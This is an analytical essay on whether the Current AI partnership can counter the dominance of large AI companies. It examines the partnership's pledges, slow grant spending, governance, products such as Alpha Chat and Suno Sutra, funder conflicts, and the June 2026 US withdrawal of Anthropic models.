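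A middle power can do a lot with existing methods and modest compute, but the companies with the most chips will probably discover the new methods, and they don't have to share them.

If Tisné is right that models will become commodities, he has more reason to worry about chips and cloud computing, because power and profit should move to whatever stays scarce. A hospital could choose among ten free models and still have to run all of them on Nvidia's chips in one of three companies' clouds. Tisné says the value will lie in applications, but there too the advantage may go to companies that already sell software to every hospital. Brookings, an American think tank, calls compute a "strategic moat" that lets the company controlling it determine whose models compete and whose start-ups grow.

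He could reply that a modest public fund can change the supply of data but not the chip market, and that smaller models reduce how much compute a country needs. Both replies are reasonable and justify his order of spending, but that spending would leave the most concentrated part of the AI stack unchanged.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Four months after Tisné's essay, the US government showed the risk of depending on a few actors. On 12 June 2026 it barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department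 lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

A hospital in Nairobi that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model for nearly three weeks, with no say in the decision and no idea how long it would last. A downloaded model running on the hospital's own machines would have kept working. This strongly supports Tisné's idea of resilience. A second supplier would have helped too, because the order covered only two models and the hospital could have switched to one of OpenAI's. But switching to OpenAI would not protect the hospital against an order covering all advanced American models.

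Open weights do not remove the need for chips. In July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, noted that releasing the weights would let other organisations host the model. Those organisations would still need enough compute to run it.

The location of those chips makes a big difference. If the Nairobi hospital runs its downloaded model on a rented American cloud, the US government could order the cloud company to cut the hospital off, perhaps as quickly as Anthropic cut off its customers. A ban on chip exports would take longer to hurt a hospital that owns its machines, because they would keep working until they wore out. Resilience in Tisné's sense therefore requires enough locally controlled compute to keep essential services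 running. That is far less than a company needs to train a frontier model, but Tisné does not say how much it is or who should pay for it.

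## Can Current AI act as a counterweight to the dominant companies?

Current AI is Tisné's main attempt to put his argument into practice. Its backers announced it on 11 February 2025 in a MacArthur Foundation press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025). They described it as a $400 million investment in open standards and tools, wider access to datasets, and accountability, which includes auditing AI systems. They said it would focus on subjects including healthcare, science and linguistic diversity.

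### Pledges and spending

The $400 million is a pledge. Kahn (2025), in Fortune's report on the launch, called it an "initial endowment", which would normally mean money already in the bank. In a July 2025 post, Current AI (2025) described itself only as "backed by over $400 million". A year later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI’s ‘public option’* (2026) put total commitments at more than $400 million, so they do not seem to have grown much. Neither figure shows how much the funders have paid in. France's share is €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total.

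Spending has been slow. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. They totaled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the pledge. It has also paid for staff and its own products, so its total spending must be higher.

Current AI's five-year goal is $2.5 billion. The MacArthur Foundation's page about the partnership calls this the "total" Current AI aims to raise after an initial $400 million, which probably means the first pledge counts towards the goal, leaving $2.1 billion to find. To raise that by February 2030, Current AI would have needed about $590 million a year from July 2026 onwards. More recent descriptions have Current AI "mobilising" $2.5 billion, which may be an easier target, because in development finance the word often covers money that other organisations spend alongside a fund. The goal averages $500 million a year, close to the €500 million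 a year that the French commission on which Tisné sat had proposed for an international fund.

Nine governments take part in Current AI, though some reports say eight because they leave out France. The press release mentions eight governments in its text but lists nine "country partners": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kahn also counted France and eight others. France is the only government among the seven "core partners", alongside AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The backers credited part of the $400 million to "other leading governments" without giving amounts, so some of the other eight may have contributed little or no money.

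### Who runs it

Tisné chairs Current AI but doesn't manage it. The partnership announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and before that founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for children. Current AI therefore spent most of its first year without a permanent chief executive, which helps explain the late grants.

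Bdeir called the organisation "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once" in an interview with MIT Solve's podcast, which Graham wrote up as *Open Source Is Mischief*. She accepted that this combination makes it complicated to run. The launch press release names the funders but contains no rule about who approves grants or what happens when a grant might hurt a funder's business. Such rules would settle Valente and Brito Cruz's question of who defines the public interest.

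### What it has paid for and built

The first grants, averaging $800,000 each, went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web, they fund datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems. These projects cover all three areas from the launch, but none of them is about health, although Tisné's main example of a dataset worth paying for was cancer records.

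Bdeir's interests seem to have shaped the choice. Two years before the podcast, she asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. The image showed tiny, nearly empty plates, orange hummus and tabbouleh with hardly any parsley. She spent a day trying to work out why, and partly blames training images that reflect Western ideas of the Arab world. At Current AI, this led to a grant programme on preserving culture. Language data is also easier to start with than cancer data, because a community can record its own speech in months, while a cancer dataset would take years.

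Current AI also builds things itself, usually with partners. In India it worked with Bhashini, the government's language technology division, on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized open source device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The partners showed it in Delhi in February 2026. Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone* calls it a prototype. The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma Innovation Challenge*, about a challenge that builds on the device, calls it a "reference device", meaning a design for others to copy and adapt. Suno Sutra fits Tisné's idea of resilience well, because it works offline and so no foreign government or cloud company can switch it off. But it will make little difference to farmers until somebody makes it cheaply and in large numbers.

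The most ambitious product is Alpha Chat, an open source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from parts such as a model, safety tools and computing power. It runs on Apertus, a model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The chatbot shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and avoids presenting itself as a person.

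Apertus is unusually open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praised a Swiss public consortium, evidently the one behind Apertus, for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Alpha Chat therefore comes closer to Tisné's definition of open than a chatbot built on Kimi or GLM would, but its quality may suffer as a result. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI chose the model after an independent evaluation of its provenance, openness, governance and command of languages. That list does not include general ability, which is what most people want from a chatbot.

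There is no good evidence yet of how well Alpha Chat works or how many people use it. EPFL, which calls it experimental, gives no test scores or user numbers, and neither does The Next Web. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* later introduced a second version under the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." Alpha Chat is only the first milestone in a twelve-month project, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished product. Still, Current AI has so far shown only that it can assemble a chatbot quickly, as many start-ups can, and not that people who could use ChatGPT would choose Alpha Chat.

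In the same month, Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map, a catalogue of open AI products. Willison (2026), a software developer, reported in *Open Source AI Gap Map* that the first version covered 421 products in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Willison was more excited by the underlying data, which anyone may reuse, than by the map. The small number of datasets fits Tisné's view that data has fallen behind. But the count alone is weak evidence, because another 24,400 items had not yet been researched and one good cancer dataset could be worth more than a hundred software libraries.

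### Is $500 million a year enough?

If Current AI meets its goal, it will have $500 million a year. The OECD gave a 2026 forecast of $660 billion in investment by the five largest American technology firms, a rate at which they would spend $500 million in less than seven hours. Not all of that investment is for AI, but if only half of it were, it would still be 660 times Current AI's annual goal.

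Whether this matters depends on what Current AI is trying to make. At Goldstein and Salib's rough figure of $1 billion, training one frontier model would take two years of the full budget. At DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, the same budget would pay for about a hundred training runs a year, not counting research costs. So Current AI could never keep up with the leaders, but with the full sum it could pay for capable smaller models and a lot of data.

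Bdeir rejects the comparison. "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm", she told TechCrunch, as quoted by The Next Web. She is right about datasets, because once someone has paid for recordings of a Kenyan language, a thousand developers can copy them for almost nothing.

A chatbot is different, because every answer uses compute. If ten million people each asked a free chatbot 20 questions a week, it would give 10.4 billion answers a year. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost about $10 million, which Current AI could afford. At one cent each, they would cost $104 million, more than a fifth of the full $500 million and over 30 times its first round of grants. With ten times as many users, the cost would exceed $1 billion. Bdeir wants a public alternative "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web. But the web spread partly because website owners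 paid for their own servers, whereas somebody would have to pay for all of a free chatbot's computing. Suno Sutra avoids this problem because it runs on the owner's device.

Tisné wanted to prioritize data and tools over compute. Bdeir describes Current AI's mission as building a whole stack "from hardware all the way to the applications". That is a much larger job, and the part that serves the public directly will become more expensive to run as it succeeds.

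A counterweight can be useful without matching the companies' spending if it gives their customers an alternative. If Kenya's health ministry rented a Swahili advice line from Google, and open data had made a local version nearly as good, the ministry could negotiate a lower price by threatening to switch, even if it never did. The threat would be credible only if the local version worked well and could be expected to stay online for years. Current AI would strengthen its case more by publishing test results comparing Alpha Chat with the leading chatbots in, say, ten languages than by announcing another billion dollars.

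### Money from Google and Salesforce

Google sells AI models, chips and cloud computing, and it also helps to fund Current AI, which promises an alternative to companies like Google. Bdeir's answer is that the backers "are not investors, they're funders", so they expect no financial return. That removes one conflict of interest, but a funder can have influence without owning shares, particularly over an organisation that still has to raise $2.1 billion. For example, Current AI's staff might decide not to propose a grant for software that helps hospitals leave Google's cloud, without anyone at Google having to block it.

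Google also has ordinary business reasons to support open technology. Open datasets can improve its Gemini models, and developers who use open models may rent its cloud to run them.

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, has supported Current AI since its launch. In 2026 the two agreed to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models neglect. That January, Google had bought a stake in Sakana, in a deal meant to help promote Gemini in Japan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Boost Gemini’s Presence in Japan* (2026). Sakana has also announced an investment from Salesforce. Two of Current AI's funders, Google and Salesforce, therefore own part of a company that is helping to build its alternative, and Google wants that company to promote its proprietary model. The stack could still turn out well, and Japanese developers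 would be free to use it without Google. But Sakana will have a reason to prefer Gemini wherever the open version competes with it.

A better defence of Current AI than Bdeir's is that no company controls the whole budget, a quarter of it comes from France, and the work so far does not appear to favour Google. An offline device needs no cloud, and audit tools could one day embarrass any of the funders. Current AI could make this defence much stronger by publishing what each funder has paid and barring funders from decisions that affect their own products.

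People also point to a link between the Omidyar organisations and Anthropic. In 2024, Omidyar Network's then chief executive led a group of philanthropies that invested in the company. Omidyar Network is only a sister organisation of Tisné's AI Collaborative, so the investment does not make Tisné or Current AI a shareholder in Anthropic. But two organisations with the same founders have, between them, backed both a leading developer and alternatives to such developers. Tisné should disclose the connection when he writes about concentration, though it barely weakens his argument.

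### France's interests

Kahn saw Current AI as part of France's push at the Paris summit to frame AI policy around opportunities rather than just risks. A critic could say this suited the companies, which appeared there as partners in the public interest for sums that were small to them, while binding rules on audits or data would have cost them more.

President Macron also gave the partnership a national purpose, saying in the press release that it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". In the same release, Tisné spoke of openness and the public interest. These aims could conflict, for example if the French government wanted its €100 million to go to French companies. There is little sign of that so far. The first grants went to Kenya, Lebanon and Brazil, and Alpha Chat runs on a Swiss model, although the head of France's Mistral was one of the 11 business figures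 who endorsed Current AI at its launch.

### Who gains from open data?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, argues that open data may help the largest companies most, because anyone can download an open dataset but the companies with the most chips, engineers and users can do the most with it.

Suppose a Kenyan start-up makes software that transcribes Kikuyu and gets 40 words in every 100 wrong, while Google's version gets 25 wrong. Current AI then pays for a large open set of recordings, and both versions improve to 15 mistakes per 100 words. The start-up has caught up on accuracy, but Google can send its improved version to millions of Android phones overnight, while the start-up still has to find customers one at a time. If the start-up fails, Google will have one fewer competitor as well as the free data.

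Kikuyu speakers still benefit from this, since their phones now work in their language. Whether it is good news for Current AI depends on which of its aims matters more. Open data helps people the market has neglected, even when Google is the company using it, but it is a much less reliable way to reduce Google's power.

Current AI responds by letting communities keep control of their data. Bdeir complains that large companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she says, missionaries' Bible translations became training data before the communities had given any consent. The Amazon project keeps data inside the territory for this reason. Mozilla describes a similar approach in New Zealand, where a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that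 gave them.

This protects communities better, but it isn't open in Tisné's sense, which would let Google use the data too. Current AI has to choose between protection and openness each time it pays for a dataset. One compromise would be a licence that is free for small companies and public bodies but not for large companies, whose fees would go to the people who supplied the recordings. Someone would have to enforce it, and it is hard to detect whether a company has trained a model on a particular set of recordings. Bdeir admits that none of the first grantees has fully solved the question of who owns the data.

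Tisné's argument from his years working on data rights applies here. One speaker's refusal has little effect if her neighbours have recorded enough Kikuyu to train the model, so a community needs a way to decide together. Current AI may do more for his original cause by paying people to work on that than by building a chatbot.

### Does funding alternatives leave market power in place?

AI Now, an American research institute, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argue that paying for alternatives leaves the companies' market power intact. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related point in *Open Source*, an interview that AI Now published before the Delhi summit. She said that open source software arguably spread control more widely, but that open source AI does not.

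The difference in cost supports Whittaker's claim. A student can run most open source programs on an old laptop and change them in an afternoon, while the best open models still need a rack of expensive chips. But her claim is too broad when applied to small models. Suno Sutra runs on a handheld device, and its users don't depend on a cloud company.

Tisné replies that governments should also shape markets, as Britain did with open banking. Bdeir relies more on demand. She told MIT Solve that safety alone will not sell openness, and that the best selling point now is "resilience and sovereignty", because governments worry about American political decisions affecting the technology companies they rely on. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 must have made that pitch easier.

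Neither reply shows that Current AI can weaken the companies by itself, and it probably can't. A locked-in hospital will not switch to an open product, however good, without a rule that makes its supplier hand over the records. But that rule would be of little use if the only other products came from two more giant companies. Governments that want a counterweight will therefore have to pay for both regulation and open alternatives. The eight that joined France at the launch have not yet said publicly how much they will contribute to either.
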